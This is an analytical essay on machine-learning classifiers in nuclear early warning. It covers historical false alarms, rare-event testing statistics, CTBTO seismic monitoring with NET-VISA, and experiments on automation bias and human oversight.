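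Officers soon recognised the alarm as false. According to most accounts, it helped that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. A better classifier could have helped too, since the moon's echo doesn't change speed the way a missile's does. But it would probably have needed examples of such echoes, and the radar was too new to have many. Astronomers can predict the moon's position years ahead, so a fixed rule that rejected echoes from that direction was a simpler and more reliable remedy.

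The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is the strongest case for better classification. A satellite reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, had instructions to pass such a warning to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm.

The satellites followed long, looping orbits and looked across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising plume would stand out against cold space. This angle normally avoids clutter from the ground. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist, reconstructed the geometry in *Reducing a Common Danger* (2001) and found that the satellite, the sun and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The software processed a real infrared signal and gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, so the false alarm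 did not require an electronic fault.

A classifier that tracked brightness and movement over time might have rejected the flashes, depending largely on whether its training data included that alignment of sun and satellite, which occurs only around certain dates. A second satellite at a different angle would have been a better safeguard, since the same cloud was unlikely to reflect sunlight towards both.

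In interviews years later, Petrov said he had thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he had distrusted the new satellite system. He also said he had never been certain and had put the chances that the alarm was real at about even. Ground radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack for many minutes, and they ultimately detected nothing.

Most of that reasoning could go into a program. Missiles are easy to count, and the program can give less weight to reports from a system that has made errors before. It is harder to decide how strongly a report of only five missiles should count as evidence against a real attack. A rule that treats reports of small attacks as false alarms would have worked in 1983, but an enemy who knew the rule could avoid a response, for example by firing only a few missiles at Moscow to kill the Soviet leaders. Petrov's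 judgement was right, but it rested on an assumption about American strategy that nobody could test.

Petrov's decision probably mattered less than the popular story suggests. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither Russia nor the United States would decide to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system, and that radars and intelligence would also have to confirm an attack. The statement is self-serving, but it describes a sensible procedure, and Petrov was several steps below anyone who could order a launch. He spared those people a decision under pressure by reporting a false alarm. The case still shapes debate; Richter and Tom cite a 2021 article in China's military newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated nuclear retaliation.

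### A real rocket with the wrong meaning

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators correctly detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile launched from a US submarine. Even a single missile might have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could disable radars and communications before other missiles arrived. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for consulting his commanders.

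The rocket was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, the crews could tell that it was not heading for Russia.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was. Relations between Russia and the West were fairly good, and Yeltsin's consultation may have been more precaution than preparation. Forden emphasises that Russia's satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no mass launch. That was useful evidence against a full-scale attack but much weaker evidence about the rocket itself, because the satellites were built to monitor those fields, not the Norwegian Sea.

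A better classifier might have saved a few minutes. Research rockets usually climb much more steeply than missiles, and López García's simulated classifier used this kind of difference. However, this rocket was larger than those scientists had previously launched from Andøya, so a program trained on the earlier launches might have rated it as more like a missile. A list of announced launches would have been far more useful. A machine can instantly compare a track with such a list if someone has entered the notice.

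### What the political situation told the crews

In Bayes' rule, political context helps set the odds of an attack before any sensor data arrive. During the 1960 false alarm, Khrushchev was visiting New York, which correctly made an attack seem implausible. In 1983 the context misleadingly made an attack seem more likely, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. An officer or a program that gave full weight to those tensions would have been more inclined to accept the satellite warning as real.

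A machine could easily use some of this information, such as a leader's travel plans, a schedule of test launches or the alert level of enemy bombers. But because no one has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, the machine has no good way to learn how much each fact should change the odds of a nuclear attack, and someone has to choose the numbers. An enemy planning a surprise attack could also make it look less likely by sending its leader abroad or announcing a test.

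Brown's confidence in human safeguards came from alarms in relatively calm moments. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, objected that a crisis or a Soviet missile test at the same time could have led to a more dangerous response, according to the National Security Archive's summary. For example, if the launches of March 1980 had happened on the night of 3 June, while NORAD's messages indicated 200 missiles, the sensors would have shown real launches. Officers could not then have dismissed the count on the grounds that no satellite or radar had detected a launch.

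Suppose, in the earlier example, that a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 before any alarm, and one computer fault then makes two sensors appear to report missiles. Software that combines the reports as if they were independent will calculate a 99.9 percent chance of attack. If the two feeds share all their errors, the correct figure is about 50 percent. In quiet times the same software would have calculated 9 percent, which an officer would probably question.

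## Training and testing a classifier for an attack that has never happened

Nobody can replace the invented odds in those calculations with measured ones. Developers of a warning classifier can learn a lot from real launches, but they have no examples of a nuclear missile attack. Weapons also change, so a new one such as a hypersonic glider may not resemble anything in the records. An opponent may also try to deceive the sensors or corrupt the data, in which case even a large set of past records is a poor guide.

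Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, notes that there are extensive records of launches of older ballistic missiles. He expects developers to need simulated data for nuclear attacks and for some newer missiles, which have flown less often. He warns that a program trained on simulated data might do well in the laboratory but fail in real conditions while still giving answers that look accurate.

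### What a perfect record can prove

Suppose a classifier has judged *n* launches and got every one right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any error rate that would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out follows in three steps:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
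- for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

After *n* independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still possible, at 95 percent confidence |
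|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

If a classifier had recognised all of 2,000 launches, the lowest reading of the Space Force's two-year total, its true miss rate could still be as high as three in 2,000. At that rate, it would miss less than half a missile on average in a salvo of 300. A single miss among the 2,000 launches would raise the upper limit to about 4.7 in 2,000.

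These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for missiles that one country fires from the same area on the same night. Suppose the 2,000 launches came in 40 salvos of 50, and that whatever made the classifier miss one missile would make it miss the whole salvo. There would then be only 40 independent trials, and the limit would rise from 0.15 to 7.2 percent.

Testers can also count only the errors that someone notices. If the satellites missed a launch that no government announced, the launch would never enter the record, and the classifier would appear to have performed better than it did.

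False alarms of an attack are even harder to rule out by testing, because the sample is measured in years of operation. To show at 95 percent confidence that a program would raise fewer than one such alarm a century, its operators would need 300 years without one. Even if the US military had kept every image since its first warning satellite in 1970, and the program processed all 56 years of them without a false alarm, the true rate could still be one every 19 years.

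For a large nuclear attack *n* is zero, so the record sets no limit at all on the error rate.

### The nearest case with open results

Most results from missile warning are secret, but scientists publish a great deal about monitoring nuclear tests. That work also involves searching for a very rare event among many harmless ones, with software making a first list and people correcting it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, but its organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) already operates a monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Of these, 155 measure ground vibrations, 54 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the ocean and 73 sample the air for radioactive material.

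The network's communication links carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025, including finished products as well as station data. The illustrative infrared detector would collect that much in about two minutes. The organisation's difficulty is working out which faint signals, recorded thousands of kilometres apart, came from the same event. It turned to machine learning despite the smaller volume of data, so volume is not the only reason to use the technique.

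Software first marks signals in each station's feed that stand out from the background. A second program groups these detections into candidate events, such as earthquakes, mine blasts or possible nuclear tests. It issues automatic lists of these events one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. Analysts then review each candidate. They reject false events, correct arrival times, separate events the software has merged and add ones it has missed.

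A missile fired from Russia at the same moment would therefore land in the United States about half an hour before the first automatic list appears. Analysts have hours or days for a task comparable to the one a warning crew must do in about three minutes.

Nuclear explosions are also extremely rare in these data. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told a meeting there had been about 2,000 in the fifty years before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. North Korea carried out three declared tests between October 2013 and November 2023. A research dataset for that period contains about 245,000 events that analysts accepted as real, or roughly 80,000 per test.

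In a statement published by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, Floyd said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere" and that it had detected all six declared tests this century. Under the exact version of the rule of three, six successes out of six are compatible with a miss rate as high as 39 percent. North Korea conducted all six tests, so they are weak evidence about explosions elsewhere. Floyd's confidence must rest mostly on physics and on the network's record with earthquakes, which produce some of the same kinds of wave. A missile classifier would need similar indirect support.

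### How NET-VISA changed the errors

The older grouping program, Global Association, looks for detections whose timing fits a common source. NET-VISA, first proposed in 2009, uses a statistical model of how events produce detections. The model includes the chance that a station will miss a real event and the chance that a detection is only noise.

NET-VISA starts with a detection and proposes an event that could have caused it. It then reassigns detections among the proposed events, adjusts each event's place, time and size to improve the fit, and deletes events with low scores. The score is a likelihood ratio. Software could use the same kind of ratio to combine satellite and radar reports. NET-VISA estimates many of the probabilities it uses from lists that analysts have already corrected.

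*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) puts the reduction in missed events at 60 percent, compared with the older program. Results from operations are similar. Between July 2018 and July 2019 the organisation ran both programs on the same detections and compared their lists with the one its analysts published:

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of analysts' events that the program missed | 30% | 14% |
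| Share of the program's events that matched nothing on the analysts' list | 56% | 53% |

NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many events as the other program, but the share of its events with no match in the analysts' list was only slightly lower. Its list was also about 16 percent longer over roughly the same period, so it probably contained about 9 percent more unmatched events. Some of these were real but too weak to meet the criteria for publication. The analysts' list is an imperfect standard, because an event that everyone missed would not be counted as a miss for either program.

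The better program gave the analysts more work. In January 2018 they began using it to find extra events after checking the older program's list. Over the next 1,200 days they saved 4.6 percent more events than in the previous 1,200, or about seven more a day. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana, 2025) reports that analysts' searches for missed events still make the final lists significantly more complete, and recommends improving the automatic stage so that analysts have less to search for.

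In 2025 CTBTO's technical working group approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for analysts, according to the organisation's annual report, which does not confirm that the switch has taken place. The approval came sixteen years after the first proposal, even though researchers could compare the program's output with analysts' corrections every day.

Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that the approved version can learn from ten years of data instead of three months, to average out changes at the stations. In a test on about eight weeks of events, the share of analysts' events it found rose from 77 to 78 percent, and a combined measure of its errors fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are small for forty times as much data, although the team also wanted results that stayed consistent over time.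 Adding records of ordinary launches to a missile classifier might likewise bring only small improvements after a certain point.

### Evidence from silent stations

NET-VISA generates candidate events, and a separate classifier can help decide which ones to reject. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested several classifiers on the organisation's first automatic list. Analysts had rejected more than 58 percent of the 587,407 candidate events in the data.

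Analysts pay close attention to stations that detected nothing. If an earthquake was large enough for a distant station to record, a closer and equally sensitive station should normally have recorded it too. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each of 45 stations would detect an event of a given size and place. They scored each candidate event by how well the detections and non-detections matched those probabilities. They had to treat stations separately if they were out of service.

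The final test used 61,658 candidates from a year the team had kept out of training. The table gives the share of false events each classifier could reject while keeping 95 percent of the real ones. Logistic regression is a simple method that adds up weighted features, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Classifier and the information it used | False events rejected |
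|---|---|
| Logistic regression: size, depth and number of stations | 30% |
| The same, plus how well arrival times and signal strengths fitted | 35% |
| The same, plus how well detections and silences fitted | 59% |
| Random forest: which stations were working and which detected something | 64% |
| Random forest with all of this information | 72% |

Adding data on which sensors had detected nothing improved the simple method far more than adding the measured signals did. A missile classifier could use similar evidence, such as a second satellite that had a clear view of the supposed launch and detected nothing, but only if the track messages recorded which other satellites had the launch area in view.

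The best of these filters lost one real event in 20. That may be tolerable in a list of earthquakes that people will check again, but it would be much more serious in a filter that hid possible missiles from a crew. Cohen and colleagues also started with only about 1.4 false events for every real one, compared with the 1,200 reported for infrared warning. At that ratio, their best filter would raise the share of real events from 42 to about 71 percent.

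In a 2025 conference abstract, Cohen and colleagues reported that low scores for events the analysts had kept often meant that the data needed important corrections. Those events scored much higher after analysts corrected them. A warning crew could likewise treat a low score as a reason to look at a track again.

### When weapons, places or sensors change

A program that learns from past earthquakes might be biased against an explosion in a place that has had none. NET-VISA's developers allowed for this by giving every location on Earth some chance of producing an event. They also checked how much location affected the program's results. For North Korea's 2013 test, the overall score was about 821, and the score for location alone was about −13. Strong signals at many stations outweighed the unusual location. A weak explosion detected by only a few stations would provide less evidence to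 offset an unusual location.

Matching new seismic signals against a library of old ones can detect much weaker events. But *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* points out that this method fails where no events have occurred before, which is a serious gap when a state could test somewhere new. Similarly, a missile-warning program that matched each plume to a library of known missiles could recognise familiar types very well and still miss a new one.

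Recent work on neural networks that detect seismic waves has run into the same problem. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) describes signals that differ from the training data as a key challenge. Sidik reports in the science magazine Eos on a 2026 detector that helps researchers find weak signals, including those from underground nuclear tests. It worked less well outside the regions in its training data, mainly for S waves, which shake the ground from side to side, but not for P waves, the faster pressure waves. Seismologists often compare the two to tell explosions from earthquakes, so a detector could find an explosion in a new region but provide poor data for identifying it.

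Old data can also contain mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) reports that neural networks missed about 10 percent of the wave arrivals behind a standard US earthquake catalogue, and calls for more reliable training data. In missile warning, many of the labels presumably come from earlier crews and software. If they dismissed a real launch as clutter, a classifier trained on their records could learn to repeat the mistake.

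A hypersonic glider usually starts its flight on a rocket booster, often one adapted from an existing missile. Its plume may therefore look familiar for the first few minutes, when an infrared classifier first has to recognise it as a missile. Once the glider separates and manoeuvres, a program trained on ballistic missiles could misjudge its path or target. The first alarm is probably more at risk from a new engine or fuel that makes the plume dimmer or changes how its brightness varies.

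New satellites can cause similar problems even if the missiles stay the same. A classifier trained on SBIRS data would receive different data from a low-orbit satellite, with a moving background and more detail. The organisation that runs the test-monitoring network reviews a station's certification after any change that significantly affects its measurements. Warning classifiers need a similar check whenever the sensors or the track-forming software changes, because results from the old equipment might be poor evidence of how well they work with the new.

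Knowledge of physics helps somewhat with unfamiliar rockets, because they too must accelerate to reach a distant target. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, a simple classifier built on expert knowledge could outperform standard machine-learning methods, especially when training examples were few. A missile classifier could compare each track with the flights that physics allows, and send a person any track that matches neither a known missile nor known clutter.

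### An opponent who chooses the conditions

The rule of three assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the test cases. An attacker would break that assumption by looking for conditions in which the classifier fails and launching under them. A classifier that missed only one launch in 10,000 in ordinary testing could miss every launch made under those conditions.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, described two general weaknesses of machine learning. False inputs can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and corrupted training data can make it learn the wrong thing. They wrote that training could reduce the first weakness but that no one had a complete solution. They did not consider older rule-based programs a safe alternative, because these often perform poorly in unfamiliar situations.

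Much of the cited research concerns images that an experimenter can change directly. An opponent trying to deceive a warning satellite would have to change the heat that reached the sensor or break into a protected computer network. Both are harder, and secrecy about the classifier would make a precise deception harder still. Yet secrecy prevents outside researchers from finding the classifier's weaknesses before an opponent does. An opponent can influence some of the training data without breaking into anything, because many of the examples come from its own test launches and it decides how to conduct them.

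Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government agencies were unlikely to be among the first to use machine learning for nuclear operations. Three years later, Space Systems Command chose to fund Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks.

Cohen and colleagues designed their classifier with deception in mind. An event's location helps predict whether it is real, because false events are more common in some places. The researchers left location out of the final decision so that a state could not escape detection by testing where the classifier was most likely to dismiss an event as false. Location affected the result only through the estimates of which stations should have detected the event. Designers of a missile filter would face the same choice. Rejecting tracks from places with no known launch sites would remove many false ones, but it would also leave an obvious gap that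 an attacker could exploit with submarines or mobile launchers.

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to interpret a missing detection when a state may be hiding something. A US undersecretary, Thomas DiNanno, said that a secret nuclear test took place at China's Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. The test-ban organisation reported no seismic events consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities: the explosion was too weak for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. He adds that the network's detection limit varies by region and is too high to catch a weapon-sized explosion that a state has muffled underground. This contradicts Floyd's broader assurance. Researchers could reanalyse the recordings years later with more sensitive methods, but a warning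 crew has to interpret a missing signal while any missile is still in flight.

### What simulation can and cannot establish

Developers can simulate attacks that have never happened to test whether the software keeps up with hundreds of missiles at once, whether it confuses tracks that cross, and whether a failed satellite makes it miscount the missiles. They can also vary a missile's brightness or path to find the point at which the classifier stops recognising it. A failure in simulation is often more informative than a success because it gives engineers a specific fault to investigate.

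A classifier that succeeds in simulation may still miss real missiles. If it recognised every missile in a million simulated launches, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about three in a million with 95 percent confidence, but only for launches produced by that simulator. If there is a one in 100 chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the classifier miss half of all real missiles, the expected miss rate for real launches is at least 0.5 percent, however many simulations the developers run.

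False events are particularly difficult to simulate. Cohen and colleagues could model real earthquakes using the physics of seismic waves, but they had no model for the false events in the organisation's lists, which arise in many ways and depend on the software. Instead, they built a simplified world with sensors along a line. In one version, they made false events by combining signals from two unrelated sources. This let them compare methods under controlled conditions, but they had to measure the actual network's error rate on real data.

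Engineers working on missile warning can calculate roughly how a rocket will fly and how hot its exhaust will be, but they cannot list every pattern of cloud, sunlight and sensor fault that might look like a missile. A sensible compromise is to insert simulated missiles into recordings of real backgrounds. The clutter is then real, but it includes only what sensors have already recorded.

*A Virtual Experiment to Quantify Gains in Explosion Monitoring Techniques* similarly combines signals from real and simulated events, in and around the US test site in Nevada. Researchers first measured how well a typical monitoring system performed, then introduced new methods and measured the gain or loss. This comparison is more trustworthy than an absolute error rate because a flaw in the simulation may affect both versions similarly. It can support a claim that a new classifier is better than the old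 one, but it cannot show that either would work in a nuclear war.

### Recognising missiles and leaving the attack to people

Supporters of machine classification can answer much of this by pointing out that the classifier only has to recognise missiles, of which there are thousands of examples. People can then decide whether those missiles amount to a nuclear attack. A missile on a test flight burns the same fuel as one carrying a nuclear warhead and leaves the ground in much the same way, so records of tests are strong evidence of what a wartime launch would look like.

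Nuclear-test monitoring supports this division of work. NET-VISA, which only has to find events, learned almost entirely from earthquakes, yet it gave North Korea's 2013 explosion a very high score. The organisation passes its data and analysis to the treaty's member states, which judge whether someone has broken the ban.

The reply largely holds for a familiar type of missile that flies alone or in a small group and is seen by a sensor like those that supplied the training data. It is less convincing for the launches that matter most in a nuclear war. Many recent examples come from regional wars, in which countries mostly fire shorter-range missiles. If only 40 of 2,000 recorded launches were intercontinental missiles, detecting all 40 would still allow a miss rate of up to 7.2 percent for that class.

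Large salvos are rarer still. A classifier might recognise each missile on its own but fail when hundreds of plumes overlap, and a whole salvo counts as only one trial for that kind of failure. After five large salvos without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Simulation can reduce this uncertainty if the problem is processing speed or confusion between tracks, which engineers understand fairly well, but it helps less with causes they haven't thought of.

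The reply also applies only to software limited to classification. The alert system that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September would also look for "predictive threat behaviors", and it would have no examples of behaviour before a nuclear missile attack to learn from.

A program that only recognises missiles can still influence human judgement, because officers rely partly on the number and type of missiles they see. If a filter wrongly discarded every missile of one new type, officers might conclude that the attack was small or that submarines were not taking part, even though every missile they saw was correctly labelled.

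## What people can still judge after a machine has sorted the data

Human judgement is a safeguard only if an officer would have some reason to disagree with the software when it was wrong, and enough time to act on it. In November 1979 the officers at Strategic Air Command had such a reason, because some sensor data reached them without passing through the computer and contradicted its display. An officer who sees only the tracks that a filter lets through would have no such reason if the filter discarded a missile, because nothing on the screen would look wrong.

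A hypothetical example shows the value of an analyst's independent judgment. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 100 of every 10,000 missiles as harmless, and an analyst who studied the images without knowing the classifier's result would recognise 90 of those 100.

| What the analyst sees | Missiles lost out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The image first, then the machine's verdict | 10 |
| The verdict first, so that the analyst accepts half of the errors he or she would have corrected | 55 |
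| Only the tracks the machine has passed | 100 |

Ninety is probably too high, because a plume that the program classified as cloud may also look like cloud to the analyst. The analyst's opinion then adds little, even when the analyst judges first.

### Ranking, hiding and scoring

A program can rank every track by how suspicious it looks, hide those it classifies as harmless, or give each track a confidence score and leave the decision to people. Ranking removes no tracks, but it can still leave a missile unexamined. A crew of six, working in pairs and spending ten seconds on each track, could examine only 54 tracks in three minutes. If the software formed 200 tracks in that time, 146 would go unexamined, and the crew would miss a missile ranked 55th just as if the software had deleted it. A filter that hid 80 percent of the 200 would leave 40, which the same crew could examine in under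 two and a half minutes.

When there are more tracks than the crew can examine, ranking them in effect hides the low-ranked ones. Ranking still has the advantage that the crew can look further down the list when they are less busy.

Either system can keep its rejected tracks for someone to check later. If a filter discarded 5,000 tracks a month, including five real launches, an analyst who reviewed a random 500 would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one launch. Over six months of such reviews, the chance would rise to 96 percent. Sampling would eventually expose a faulty filter, but it would hardly help the crew on duty during a launch.

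When a program gives a track a confidence score, people can still see the track, but the problem becomes how they use the score. NORAD's warning teams have to report no, medium or high confidence, and an officer with little time left might turn a score of 93 percent into "high" without making any judgment of their own. Everyone further up the chain would then take the report for a human assessment. If they could also see the program's score, they might treat the two as independent assessments.

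A score is more useful when shown with the evidence behind it, such as the short clip of the plume and its surroundings. Ray and colleagues' small trial with satellite operators supports showing the two together.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A filter that hides tracks makes errors of omission likely even among crews with no bias, because they cannot check tracks they do not know about.

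Horowitz and colleagues warned that badly designed automation could make early warning harder for its users to understand, and that in a crisis they might defer to the automation instead of using their own judgement. They also thought that well-designed automation could give decision-makers more time.

Better software does not eliminate automation bias and may make it worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew whose warning classifier had been right for months would have had little practice in noticing its mistakes.

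In two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification. The units' established practice also favoured the automated settings. A soldier who followed that practice was obeying the organisation, which is a different problem from individual overconfidence in a machine. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in warning that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves.

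People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the advice is better. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. US Navy investigators found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. The crew may therefore have misread the system more than they distrusted it.

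Repeated false alarms can make crews distrust a system. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that distrust grows once a system has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. If only one track in 241 is a real launch, as in the earlier calculation for Northrop Grumman's filter, a crew is right to doubt each new track. But it would be a mistake to doubt an alarm with much stronger evidence just as much, or to keep doubting after engineers had fixed the fault. Ten false alerts in a row also don't show that real ones are rare, since by the exact formula behind the rule of three, they are still compatible with about one alert in four being real.

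The alarms of June 1980 show how quickly people adjust. Officers responded less strongly when the same fault caused a second alarm three days after the first, and they were right. If real missiles had appeared that day, though, the officers might have lost some of the few minutes they had because of their experience with the first alarm. Similarly, Petrov's distrust of a new satellite system served him well in 1983 because the system happened to be wrong.

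A filter that removes most false tracks could therefore reduce distrust and increase automation bias at the same time, so its designers would need to test for both effects.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The largest experiment on military advice from AI is Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

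The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Willingness to follow the machine seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with a lot. The effect is modest, and all the factors in the basic statistical model together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who changed an answer.

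More skilled people were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The most skilled also paid attention to the description of the AI, following the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 16 percent when it was not. The description barely influenced people with below-average trust in AI in general.

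Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between friend and enemy. With accuracy that low, they had good reason to accept advice from a system described as thoroughly tested. Many of the changed answers therefore probably reflected sensible reliance rather than automation bias, and the average rate of changed answers is weak evidence of how trained operators would behave.

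Kahn and colleagues addressed this gap by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a participant could check the answer by eye, the results were as follows:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
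| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because the shares seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them. The third row is more relevant for judging a safeguard. Its figures are also adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill doesn't fully explain why they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The margins of error are fairly wide, from 4 to 12 percent for the cadets and from 15 to 21 percent for the public.

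Kahn and colleagues read the last row as a sign that algorithm aversion is common and that West Point's training does not reduce it, which is a stronger conclusion than the counts support. If about half of the advice was correct, 45 percent of all trials would be roughly 90 percent of the trials with correct advice. Such a high figure probably includes many participants who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. The researchers say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer, so their experiment is better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

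The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the recommendations were random, so the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. Trust based on such a description is justified only if the testing was sound, and nobody can fully test a warning classifier for a nuclear attack.

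The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed it. The cadets were also students and had little of the experience that officers who watch warning screens have. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with enlisted leaders and mid-career and senior officers, who might be more or less prone to the bias.

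Both experiments resemble a favourable version of the scoring arrangement, because participants saw the picture and committed to an answer before they received the machine's recommendation. A crew that saw a score beside the track from the start would have no first opinion of its own to defend. Neither experiment tested ranking or hiding. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving a recommendation. An experiment on hidden tracks would have to leave some real targets off the screen and check whether participants looked for them.

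If a warning officer followed wrong advice as often as a cadet did, about 8 percent of the time, two officers judging separately would both follow it in about 0.7 percent of cases. Officers who read the same score on the same screen are not judging separately, so the true figure would lie between 0.7 and 8 percent. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, designs that make people engage with the output and verify it reduce automation bias most. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Asking one officer to assess the clip before the score appears would be consistent with these findings, but it would use some of the crew's three minutes.

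### When people expected an attack

No experiment can reproduce the fear of being under attack, so the best evidence of how it affects judgement comes from air defence. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and a few days later Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq. Within hours, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The crew expected an American attack and so mistook the airliner on their radar for a cruise missile.

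Iranian investigators reported that the crew had failed to realign its radar correctly after moving the unit, which left an error of 107 degrees in the direction of everything it detected. A program would not have been afraid, and in the seconds available it could have compared the aircraft's radar echo, speed and climb with those of a cruise missile and checked the schedule of civilian flights. But given the same radar data, it would have looked for the airliner's flight plan in the wrong part of the sky. It would have needed a check on the radar's alignment to do better than the crew. The investigators also said that the crew fired without its commanders' approval, the second human opinion that should have been the safeguard.

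On 2 March 2026, two days into the US-Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that day that all three went down and that the six crew members ejected safely. Axios' *U.S. fighter jet shot down in Iran* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, also report the three losses. Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, wrongly says that the Kuwaitis fired but did not hit the aircraft.

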